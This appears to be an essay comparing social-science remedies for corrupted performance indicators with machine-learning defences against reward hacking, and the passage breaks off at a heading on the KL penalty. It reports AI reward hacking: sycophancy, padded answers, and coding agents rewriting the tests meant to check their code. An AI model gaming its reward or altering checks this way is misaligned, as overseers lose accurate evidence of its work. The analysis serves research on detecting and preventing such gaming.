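# Protecting indicators from corruption: remedies from program evaluation and their counterparts in machine learning

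## How indicators become corrupted and how the remedies pair up

An indicator is a number people use to stand for something they cannot measure directly, such as a waiting time for the quality of a hospital's care or a test score for what a child has learned. Governments and firms use indicators to decide who gets money or promotion, which tends to corrupt them. An indicator is corrupted when it stops being a good guide, or the work behind it changes for the worse, because something depends on its value. Much of the damage comes from gaming, which is raising the number in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it.

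Program evaluation, the branch of social science that studies whether public programs work, has been collecting remedies for corrupted indicators since the 1970s. Machine learning met the problem later, when engineers began to train models on scores that only roughly match their aims. The field has developed its own remedies, many of which look like the older ones under different names. It is less clear how similar they really are, and whether evidence from one field is much use in the other.

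### Campbell's law and its two halves

The usual starting point is a rule from the American social psychologist Donald Campbell. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted this as two laws, and it is useful to distinguish them.

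Suppose a hospital's funder pays it according to the share of emergency patients whom a doctor sees within four hours, and that share rises from 80% to 95%. (England's health service has had a four-hour target.) The reception desk could cause this rise by starting the clock late, so that a five-hour wait is recorded as three and a half. This makes the reported share false without changing patients' care. Doctors could also cause it by seeing patients who are nearing the four-hour mark before a sicker patient who arrived twenty minutes ago. Care then gets worse, even though every recorded time is accurate.

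Starting the clock late makes the indicator less valid, while reordering the queue distorts the work itself. The two problems often occur together, because a share that rises while care declines is no longer a sign of good care, even if the records are honest. But they need different remedies, since an auditor who checks the clock against the ambulance log will catch the receptionist and find nothing wrong with the queue. Campbell saw both problems in school testing, where scores that become the goal of teaching lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching.

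Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is closely related to Campbell's law. Most people know it from a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure. People often use the two names interchangeably, but Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, writes that Campbell observed people exploiting the metrics others judged them by, whereas Goodhart noticed that a statistical regularity can break down once the rules of the system change. Neither was quite the first to describe this kind of problem. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the idea back to Robert Merton's 1936 law of unintended consequences and to Steven Kerr's classic management paper on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

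### Training a model on a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the user sees one response drawn from those probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns a prompt into probabilities over responses. Training on a reward changes these probabilities.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more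 likely. This last step repeats many thousands of times.

OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. By Lambert's account, the team used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. They also added a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. They said they did this to limit overoptimization of the reward model. According to Lambert, most implementations still include such a penalty in 2026.

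The proxy reward is the score used in training, and it matches the designers' aim imperfectly, whatever its source. Developers now use AI judges and automatic checks, such as running the model's code against a set of tests, as well as reward models built on human preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as lossy summaries of what people want. Even an automatic check, which looks like the most reliable of the three, rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning as much as a sound derivation if it tests only the final answer.

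Repeated training amplifies small errors in the proxy. Suppose that two answers to a question are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one slightly higher because human raters tended to mistake length for thoroughness. Each update makes long answers slightly more likely, and after enough rounds the policy pads nearly everything it writes. Wang and colleagues report this pattern for length and for sycophancy, which is agreement with users whether or not they are right. Lambert's example of sycophancy is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Behavior that earns proxy reward but that the designers would not endorse is called reward hacking.

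Measuring the harm requires a second score that training does not optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. Its score, the gold reward, was the more trusted score and stood for the true aim. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as proxy rewards. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked, and then fell. Overoptimization is training past that peak, where a higher proxy reward goes with a lower gold reward.

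Part of the gap between the two scores is arithmetic and needs no gaming at all. If an observed score is true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed around zero, then the quality to expect behind an observed score *s* is

$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality and noise have equal variances, a hospital that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better, because selecting high scorers also selects lucky ones. Choosing the best of many responses by proxy reward has the same effect. Under these assumptions, the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, but more slowly. It fell instead, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be less well-behaved than assumed or that there is some other cause. Wang and colleagues offer the most likely explanation, which is that strong optimization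 moves the policy toward responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the scores of those responses depend on surface features.

The numbers that engineers normally watch don't show any of this. During overoptimization, the proxy reward rises as it should, and the distance from the reference policy can stay within its set bound. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that only a separate gold evaluation, outside the training loop, reveals the decline. The board of the four-hour hospital is in the same position if it sees only the four-hour share.

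Both halves of Campbell's law apply in machine learning. Models distort their work when they pad their answers. The indicator loses validity most plainly when coding agents rewrite the tests meant to check their code, because a perfect pass rate is then no evidence that the code works. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that models move from the first behavior to the second as they become more capable. They name the two stages after Goodhart and Campbell, but the names fit poorly because Campbell's own statement covers both.

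### The remedies in pairs

Manheim's remedies for human organizations include using several metrics, keeping them secret, relying on human judgement and limiting how hard anyone maximizes them. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) already applied similar remedies to AI, recommending using several metrics, adding qualitative accounts and giving the people affected a say. The table pairs each remedy with the machine learning technique that most resembles it.

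| Remedy in evaluation | At the four-hour hospital | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators | Count infections and return visits as well as waits | Reward-model ensemble: several reward models, one combined score |
| Undisclosed measures | Check a feature of care that staff could not prepare for | Private test set, withheld from developers and from training data |
| Replaced measures | Retire the four-hour share once nearly every hospital reaches it | Refreshed test set |
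| Measurement apart from incentives | Survey patients and keep the results out of the funding formula | Training–evaluation split, with a held-out grader that gives no signal to training |
| Weak incentives | Tie 1% of the budget to the share instead of 20% | KL penalty |
| Process indicators | Check whether each patient got the right examination | Process supervision: a reward for each step of reasoning |
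| Qualitative judgement | Send inspectors to watch and talk to people | Human raters |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. A patient survey that is never used to set the budget and a grader that is never used in training are close to the same design. Weak incentives and the KL penalty are a looser match. A small bonus reduces what staff gain from raising the number by any route, while the penalty discourages any change in the policy, including improvements. Undisclosed measures work differently in the two fields. Hospital staff cannot aim at a measure they don't know about until they work out what it is. For a model, it matters more whether the test questions have leaked into its training data or whether its developers have been tuning it against them. Human raters don't fit the pairing neatly, because their judgements are used to build the usual proxy reward as well as to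 check it.

Some remedies also have drawbacks in organizations that they lack in machine learning. Manheim warns that employees see secret or randomized metrics as unfair, and that such metrics can erode the trust an organization depends on. An engineer can hide a test from a model without raising this objection. Other weaknesses apply in both fields. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects does not reduce cheating if they can cheat on all the tests in the same way. Similarly, averaging an ensemble of reward models does not remove a bias toward long answers if all the models share it.

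Researchers disagree about whether a single mechanism underlies all these cases. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the cases from education, economics, machine learning and ecology are more than superficially alike. Wherever people or natural selection reward an imperfect proxy, they argue, a pressure arises that makes the proxy worse. They call the result proxy failure and add that it is often only partial. A common pressure would explain why the same remedies keep turning up, but a remedy still might not work equally well in a hospital and in a training run, because the pressure may bypass it in different ways.

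### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence for these remedies is of several kinds. Case reports, the oldest kind, show that something happens, which is useful when people would otherwise assume it does not. They do not show how often it happens or what would have happened without the indicator. Campbell acknowledged that his own evidence for the law was "predominantly anecdotal", and the GPT-4o episode is evidence of the same type from machine learning.

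Wang and Huang adapt a model of employee incentives from economics. They assume that good work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that effort is limited. They also assume that behavior responds to the evaluation with weight λ and to the true aim with weight 1 − λ. If the true aim gives dimension *i* the weight *wᵢ* and the evaluation gives it *rᵢ*, the weight that drives behavior is λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for a measured dimension and only (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for an unmeasured one. Under these assumptions, they prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they should, and get less whenever every dimension receives some effort.

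In a hospital example with made-up numbers, speed and careful diagnosis matter equally (both weights are 1), the funder measures only speed, also with weight 1, λ is one half, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the effort. The best split of effort is 50–50, but the model gives 80–20 in favor of speed, which reduces the total benefit by only about 5%. Under its assumptions, the theorem determines the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on the particulars of the case. The theorem does not establish whether real staff or real models satisfy those assumptions.

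Controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, provide the best evidence of cause and effect. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, so they could attribute the difference in gold reward to the proxy reward model. Machine learning has a great advantage here because a team can rerun the same training from the same starting point, while nobody can rerun a hospital's year. The weakness is that the experiment can differ from the real situation it is meant to represent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a reward model stood in for the human, so any aspect of quality that model failed to capture was also missing from the gold reward. Campbell accepted a similar criticism of social experiments, that the results of one treatment in one setting may be a poor guide to others.

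Sometimes researchers can instead use a natural experiment, a comparison they didn't arrange themselves. For example, a rule may take effect in one region but not its neighbor. Or an agency may admit applicants strictly by score, which lets researchers compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Campbell thought this second design powerful, but noted that administrators dislike it because they want to be free to make exceptions.

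Observing measures in ordinary use comes closest to showing what a hospital manager or an AI developer wants to know, because the money, the habits and the years of adaptation are all real. But it is poor at separating causes. If better-run hospitals are the ones that adopt a new indicator, their patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the indicator. Campbell considered this confusion of selection with treatment inherent in passive observation, whether quantitative or qualitative.

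## Case reports and the remedies Campbell drew from them

Most of Campbell's 1976 paper is about how to tell whether a social program has worked, and his law takes up only the last few pages. He supports it there with cases from policing, schools, factories and war, nearly all from other people's research. His remedies are brief, and some appear much earlier in the paper, in discussions of other problems.

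### The cases

Officials in some American jurisdictions judged police departments by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. A department that records 100 burglaries and solves 20 has a rate of 20%. If its officers had not recorded 20 of the unsolved ones, the rate would be 25%. Campbell notes that this evasion is hard to check because nobody else keeps a record of the complaints. Officers can also raise the number of crimes counted as solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found in the 1960s that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, and that the deal improved with each confession. Twenty such confessions would raise the department's rate from 20% to 40%. Skolnick believed that many of them were false, which would mean that the police were closing cases while the real culprits were still free.

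In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, so they had done what they promised. Most people found teaching the answers scandalous, but Campbell reports a continuing dispute over the milder practice of drilling children on similar questions from other tests.

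He also repeats rumors of subtler tricks in such programs. Some staff reportedly gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, and others reportedly admitted only the lowest scorers. The average score of such a group tends to rise on a second test even without teaching, because some of its members were unlucky on the first.

Soviet planners tried setting factory goals by the value, weight or number of products, all of which had been reasonable summaries of output before they became official goals. When the goal was value, factories kept to a single product to avoid stopping for retooling. A nail factory made its largest nails when the goal was weight and its smallest when the goal was the number of items. Campbell gives similar examples from an American employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed their interviews. When managers rated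 them by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest applicants and neglected those who most needed help. In both places the distortion changed with the indicator, which is better evidence that the indicator caused it than a single bad outcome would be. A factory that was merely badly run would have no reason to switch from large nails to small ones when its target changed.

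The body count in Vietnam began as a remedy for the American and South Vietnamese militaries' early estimates of enemy casualties, which were unbelievably large and impossible to verify. American officials replaced these estimates with a count of the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield, accepting that it might be too low. Commanders then began to judge battalions by the count, and having bodies to report became a goal alongside older ones such as gaining territory. It was often unclear who was an enemy, because fighters in a guerrilla war could be of either sex and almost any age.

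Campbell blames this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai. This is the boldest causal claim in his paper, and he offers no direct evidence about Calley's motives. Even without that claim, the case is a warning about relying on verification, because an auditor could confirm that there were twelve bodies without learning who the dead had been.

Campbell also compared vote counts in Chicago with the census there. Election officials took elaborate precautions against fraud, while census officials took few, and those were easy to evade. Yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, although he knew that the census missed many young black men. He attributed the difference to how the counts were used. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had hardly used the census.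 For decades they had even neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census. Weak safeguards can't explain the difference, because the better-guarded count was the less trustworthy one. Other explanations remain possible, since counting votes differs from counting residents in many ways besides the stakes.

### What Campbell proposed

Campbell wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption in the past and then institutionalize the arrangements that had revealed it. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had exposed the contractors. In a later experiment of the same kind, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. The evaluator looked closely because evaluation was the job, while the union's members presumably had an interest in showing that contractors were no better than teachers.

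His support for outside evaluators was qualified, however. American agencies that took evaluation seriously already kept it separate from running programs, because program staff wrote their progress reports mainly to justify next year's budget. Campbell accepted that reasoning but thought the policy was failing. Outsiders often didn't know what had happened in a program. They chose measures that fitted local aims badly, and their conflicts with staff damaged morale. He pointed out that scientists read their own meters even though their careers depend on the results, and suggested that the chance that someone else will repeat the experiment does much to keep them honest.

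Campbell therefore wanted agencies to pay program staff to evaluate their own work and to argue for their findings against those of outsiders. An outside evaluator could work like a financial auditor, who checks a firm's records rather than creating new ones. For large national programs, he proposed having two or more teams do the same evaluation. He also wanted sponsors to invite every member of an evaluation team to write a minority report, since the people who collect the data often know best how it could support a different conclusion. He was willing to end the separation between program staff and evaluators altogether, but only if others could replicate the results and a bad result no longer threatened a program's budget.

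Campbell also suggested studying indicators that seem to resist corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. By his own account, the census is a doubtful model because it may have stayed accurate only while nobody had much reason to corrupt it. The cost-of-living index is more promising. Campbell lists it among the statistics already used regularly in political decisions, so its resistance must have another explanation, which he doesn't give. One plausible explanation is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, gains nothing from a higher or lower figure, whereas the Texarkana contractors' income depended on the scores they helped to produce.

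Campbell also wanted evaluators to take qualitative evidence more seriously. He advised them to systematically gather the opinions of staff, clients, clients' families and people living nearby, instead of adding a few anecdotes at the end. If these opinions contradict the numbers, he wrote, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understand why. He compared this to a laboratory, where meters often go wrong and scientists usually notice because the readings make no sense. At the four-hour hospital, the board would have to investigate if the share of patients seen on time reached 95% while nurses and patients insisted that waits were getting longer.

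Campbell thought the qualitative side could be wrong, and he was scathing about one expensive attempt to rely on it. A federal schools program planned to send five anthropologists to study one city's schools for five years. They arrived after the reforms had begun, had never studied another American school system, and had no unreformed system for comparison. Campbell thought that parents whose older children had attended the same schools before the reforms, and teachers who had moved there from similar systems, were better placed to judge.

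Campbell's most radical proposal was that evaluators should refuse to evaluate people. He wanted them to assess only policies and programs that any competent administrator could adopt, and to remove questions about supervisors' efficiency from their surveys. He would have extended the ban to evaluations of students and welfare recipients. He thought the ban was morally right, but he also admitted to "cowardice", because administrators and clients can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if their own careers or interests are at stake. The ban addresses the cause of the corruption, since an administrator has little reason to falsify a number that cannot be used against her. But it doesn't help a government that wants to know which hospitals are badly run, or a school that has to decide which teachers to promote.

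### Ridgway's doubts about several indicators

Campbell's remaining remedy was to use multiple indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", on the reasoning that measures with different weaknesses are hard to corrupt together. He wrote that he and many others assumed this, and noted that V. F. Ridgway doubted it, but did not explain why Ridgway did.

Ridgway gives his reasons in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), which the accounting professor James Martin has summarized. Ridgway first describes the familiar problem with single measures. In one law enforcement agency, for example, investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick, easy cases as the month ended and left urgent ones waiting. He then argues that using several measures creates a new problem, because people don't know how to trade one off against another. Suppose the four-hour hospital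 counts both waits and infections, and a nurse there has a spare hour. She can see patients faster or clean more thoroughly, but she can't tell from the two indicators alone which would improve the hospital's overall performance more.

A composite measure adds several indicators together with fixed weights, so people rated on it can work out where to put their effort. If one percentage point on infections counts as much as three on waits, they can compare how much an hour spent on each would raise the total. Ridgway saw this advantage, but he also described a composite that the US Air Force used to rate its crews, which lowered morale, created hostility between crews and distorted communication. A composite is also still a single target, so anyone who can easily fake one of its parts can raise the total.

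Ridgway's objection is about motivation, so it does not apply to every use of several indicators. An evaluator who compares waits with infections to find out whether care has improved doesn't have to choose which one to work on, and a disagreement between them gives her useful information. But withholding rewards may not be enough to make several indicators safe. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, another summary of Ridgway's paper, reports his warning that staff are likely to read even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

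### Later catalogues

Later writers turned these observations into lists. The economist Peter Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, described eight harmful side effects with examples from British public services. Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, adapted the list for the health service and added a ninth, complacency. Several of the nine restate Campbell's cases in general terms. "Tunnel vision" means neglecting whatever the scheme leaves out, and "measure fixation" means pursuing success "as measured rather than as intended". As an example of measure fixation, Goddard and Smith cite the "hello nurse", whom some hospitals employed to greet emergency patients because a target required contact within five minutes.

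Goddard and Smith's work is most useful where it shows remedies interfering with each other. A hospital in the middle of a national ranking may see no reason to improve, so a manager might set it a target based on its own results from the year before. But then a hospital that could cut its average wait from 60 minutes to 40 may stop at 55, because next year's target will start from whatever it achieves. (Smith uses "gaming" only for this kind of holding back, which is narrower than the usual sense.) Comparing the hospital with similar ones removes that motive, but similar hospitals are hard to find, and an average hospital may again see no reason to improve. Goddard and Smith set out such effects in a grid of techniques and side effects, marked with plus and minus signs. The signs reflect their own judgement of what each technique is likely to do.

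Smith recommends four strategies for nearly all situations: involving staff at every level, using indicators flexibly and never as the only means of control, trying to quantify every objective, and constantly reviewing the system. To counter gaming, he suggests using a range of indicators, which complicates the manager's calculations. Ridgway had treated this complication as a drawback. Smith also suggests leaving managers unsure which indicator will count, an idea that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood later took up for England's health targets. Where outputs are very hard to measure, he sees a case for relying less on indicators and more on values that staff share with the organization, as the National Health Service had done for many years.

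*Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the report of a Royal Statistical Society working party, focused more on how officials design a scheme. It recommended writing a protocol before introducing any performance monitoring. The protocol would include definitions, plans for analysis, the perverse behavior that staff had warned about, and the steps taken to prevent it. Practitioners had often foreseen such behavior, but the designers had ignored them. For instance, if a prison service counts only "proven" assaults by one prisoner on another, a prison can improve its figure by not investigating.

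The working party also wanted independent scrutineers who would report publicly, and it favored collecting data from samples where possible, partly to guard against perverse behavior. It proposed follow-up inspections of some institutions that looked good, some that looked bad and a larger number chosen at random, with neither the inspectors nor the institutions knowing which group an institution was in. On Ridgway's question about composites, Bird and colleagues advise resisting a single summary figure, or at least leaving it to the last stage, because combining indicators can distort the assessment and the weights involve value judgements on which people may reasonably differ.

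The working party also warned of problems other than cheating. A government that wants 75% of pupils nationally to reach a reading standard may be tempted to give every class of 30 the same target. The working party calculated that, to be 99% sure of meeting it, a teacher would need a class with an expected pass rate of almost 90%, because results vary so much in small groups. Such a target puts pressure on teachers whose pupils are doing well enough, and some may respond by gaming it.

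In the most recent of the three lists, Manheim is more willing to hide information from the people being measured, and also states the drawbacks of each remedy.

| Remedy | How it hinders gaming | Costs, according to Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a measure they don't know | It fades as people see what earns rewards; those who know the measure may help others cheat; people who don't understand the underlying goal lose motivation |
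| Randomization | Chance decides which measures count, or how much | Rewards match the goal less closely; the scheme seems complicated and unfair |
| Diversification | A trick that raises one measure may not raise the rest | The scheme is harder to follow, and designers must look for loopholes in every new measure |
| Post hoc specification | The evaluator chooses or weights the measures after the work, and can drop any that people have gamed | Feedback comes late; the evaluator may choose unfairly or corruptly |

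Evaluators can avoid some of these drawbacks. Manheim suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam papers. Evaluators who choose measures afterwards can restrict themselves to removing items from a list that everyone saw in advance, or they can let an uninvolved third party choose.

Choosing which indicators to reward at random discourages tricks that improve only one indicator, but it also discourages real improvements that are equally narrow. Suppose a hospital has ten indicators, and after the year ends its funder draws two of them by lot and pays £10,000 for each one that has improved. A trick that improves a single indicator has a one-in-five chance of counting, so it earns £2,000 on average and isn't worth doing if it costs £3,000. Better staffing that improves all ten indicators earns £20,000 whichever two are drawn, so it is worth doing at a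 cost of £15,000. But a better way of preventing one type of infection, if it also costs £3,000 and improves only one indicator, isn't worth doing either. The funder could raise the payment to make it worthwhile, but the trick would then be worthwhile too.

### A parallel list from machine learning

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published a comparable catalogue for machine learning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example of reward hacking was a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and might close its eyes. They also included a few real cases. In one, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Like the Texarkana contractors, the circuit passed the test without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

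Several of the remedies they suggested for further research resemble those of the evaluators:

- **Multiple rewards.** Designers could combine different proxies for the same aim by averaging them or taking the lowest. The paper warns that some bad behavior may raise all of them together.
- **Reward capping.** An upper limit on reward removes the attraction of extreme strategies with enormous payoffs, but the robot can still reach the limit with its eyes closed.
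- **Adversarial blinding.** Training could prevent a model from learning how its reward is produced, much as Manheim would keep a metric secret from staff.
- **Trip wires.** Designers could leave a tempting loophole in place and monitor it, so that they know at once if the model uses it.
- **Adversarial reward functions.** The reward could come from a second system that actively searches for cases in which the model earns a high score for behavior that people would rate as poor.

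A trip wire is a sting operation, which none of the three evaluation catalogues recommends for public employees. The paper's remedies for reward hacking do not include the KL penalty, which is now standard, and the paper treats human oversight as a separate problem. Its discussion of reward hacking cites Goodhart's law as an idea from economics but does not cite Campbell or Ridgway. Direct borrowing therefore probably explains little of the resemblance between the lists. People who think about how someone might exploit a score seem to arrive at similar defenses, but this agreement is not evidence that the defenses work.

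### What the cases leave open

Case reports are a biased sample because a case becomes known only if somebody uncovers it. The Texarkana contractors appear in Campbell's paper because an outside evaluator was watching them. Contractors who did the same thing in a town without an evaluator would not appear in it, and contractors who taught honestly would have given him nothing to report. The cases therefore can't show how common gaming is. The same bias limits Campbell's plan to learn from how people have uncovered corruption, since there are no cases to study of tricks that existing watchdogs can't detect.

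The case reports are even less informative about remedies. The evaluator in Texarkana caught the contractors after they had taught the test, and Campbell doesn't report whether the union's vigilance in Seattle prevented anything. Finding out would require comparing similar programs with and without a watchdog. Neither Goddard and Smith's plus signs nor the similar grid in Manheim's paper comes from such comparisons. Manheim cites studies by the economist Imran Rasul and others in which more autonomy made civil servants more effective, but these studies support measuring less and provide little evidence about secrecy or randomization.

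Bird and colleagues asked for randomized trials of performance monitoring itself. They suggested, for example, taking 20 indicators and randomly dividing institutions into two groups. The first group would prioritize five indicators that the government had chosen, and the second would prioritize five of their own choice. The researchers would still need a separate measure of service quality that neither group was trying to raise.

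## Formal models of weak incentives and the KL penalty

None of these catalogues contains a method for deciding how large a bonus should be, but economists have one. In their standard model, a bigger bonus makes people work harder, and the only reason to keep it small is that people dislike risk. If a doctor's pay depends on her hospital's four-hour share, she loses money in a bad flu season through no fault of her own, and the hospital has to pay her extra to accept that risk. But the standard model fits real jobs badly, because employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave a second reason for weak incentives. Most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one can draw effort away from the others.

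### A bonus on one task of two

Suppose the doctor divides her effort, putting *e₁* into speed, which the hospital measures, and *e₂* into careful diagnosis, which it does not. The hospital offers a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each unit of *e₁*. The doctor chooses the efforts that suit her best, given the bonus, her own interest in the work and how tiring she finds it. The hospital can predict her choice and sets *b* accordingly.

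The result depends on how the tasks interact. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the usual assumption that people do nothing without a bonus. Their example is a teacher who teaches some higher-order thinking because she wants to, even though no test measures it.

To see this in numbers, let the doctor's own motivation be worth 1 to her per unit of effort on either task, and let her cost be ½(*e₁*² + *e₂*²) + 0.5*e₁e₂*. The last term makes the tasks compete. She maximizes

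$$(1+b)\,e_1 + e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) - 0.5\,e_1 e_2$$

She stops adding effort to a task when the next bit would cost her as much as it brings in. That gives two equations, 1 + *b* = *e₁* + 0.5*e₂* and 1 = *e₂* + 0.5*e₁*, with the solution

$$e_1 = \frac{0.5 + b}{0.75}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{0.5 - 0.5b}{0.75}$$

Suppose the hospital values the product *e₁e₂*, so fast care without any diagnosis and a perfect diagnosis that comes too late are both worthless.

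| Bonus | Effort on speed | Effort on diagnosis | Total effort | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The doctor works harder as the bonus grows, until all her work is useless. A small bonus helps because each extra unit of speed displaces only half a unit of diagnosis. The best bonus is 0.25, and a bonus of 0.5 is no better than none.

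If the doctor's own motivation is worth *m* per unit instead of 1, the best bonus is *m*/4, so a doctor who cares less about her work should get a weaker bonus. If she doesn't care at all, diagnosis stays at zero whatever the bonus. Raising the bonus to make up for low motivation, as an employer would with a single task, would make things worse here because diagnosis depends entirely on her own motivation.

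So far the example has counted only the hospital's benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom add up the benefits and costs to both sides, including the cost of risk, and obtain

$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

*B₁* and *B₂* are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and *C₁₂* is the rate at which effort on one task makes the other more tiring. A unit of measured effort therefore displaces *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* units of unmeasured effort. The numerator is the gain from more speed minus the loss from the diagnosis it displaces. The denominator adjusts for risk, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the measure and *r* is the worker's dislike of risk.

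For the doctor, this formula gives a best bonus of 1/7, or about 0.14, if she doesn't mind risk, and about 0.11 if *rσ*² is 1. Both are below 0.25 because the formula also includes the effort she makes in response to the bonus. If speed made diagnosis easier instead, *C₁₂* would be negative and the best bonus would be larger. If speed displaced enough diagnosis, the numerator would be negative, and in theory the hospital should pay her to be slower.

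### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless without that attention. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them between these tasks.

If the contractor gets a fixed wage, he works that number of hours and is willing to divide them however the homeowner asks. If he gets even a tiny bonus for finishing on time, his best choice is to spend every hour on speed, which makes the job worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if he is indifferent to risk. The result is this extreme because his hours are perfect substitutes. The doctor's tasks compete only partly, so a small bonus brings her hospital some benefit.

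Several business practices fit the theory. Home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to more standardized work whose quality buyers can check. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically got no bonus. A franchise owner benefits if the store stays valuable, so she has a reason to maintain it as well as to sell food. A salaried manager lacks that reason, and a sales bonus might lead him to neglect the store.

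These are observations of existing contracts, and there may be other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves note, for example, that homeowners often change their plans during the work, which would void any deadline.

Their model also offers an alternative to a weak bonus. An employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, then offer a strong bonus in the first job without drawing effort from the second. The hospital with the four-hour target could separate booking from diagnosis in this way, but it could not separate the speed of an examination from its quality.

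### Baker's model of a distorted measure

The economist George Baker reached a similar conclusion in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) without assuming a second task or risk aversion. In his model, effort can raise the measure at times when it does little for the employer, and only the worker can see when effort will raise the measure.

For example, suppose that each unit of a doctor's effort is worth 1 to patients every day. On half of all days, many patients are close to the four-hour mark, and a unit of effort raises the measure by 2. On the other days nobody is close to it, and effort doesn't change the measure. On average, a unit of effort raises the measure by 1, which equals its worth to patients. If the doctor's cost is ½*e*² and she has no motivation of her own, she puts in 2*b* on days when patients are close to the mark and nothing on the others. The average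 benefit minus cost is then *b* − *b*².

With an accurate measure, the best bonus would be 1. Here that bonus gives a net benefit of zero, because the doctor exhausts herself on half the days and does nothing on the rest. The best bonus is 0.5, for a net benefit of 0.25, and steady effort of 1 every day would give 0.5. If a unit of effort adds *V* to the true value and *P* to the measure, and both vary from day to day, the best bonus in this simple version of the model is

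$$b^* = \frac{E[VP]}{E[P^2]}$$

The bonus should therefore be weak, even if the measure is right on average, unless effort raises the measure at the times when effort does the most good. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model covers this case if effort on different kinds of days counts as different tasks.

Employers can also add a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, 1993) found that a more accurate objective measure sometimes justifies giving such judgements more weight.

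### Deriving the KL-penalized optimum

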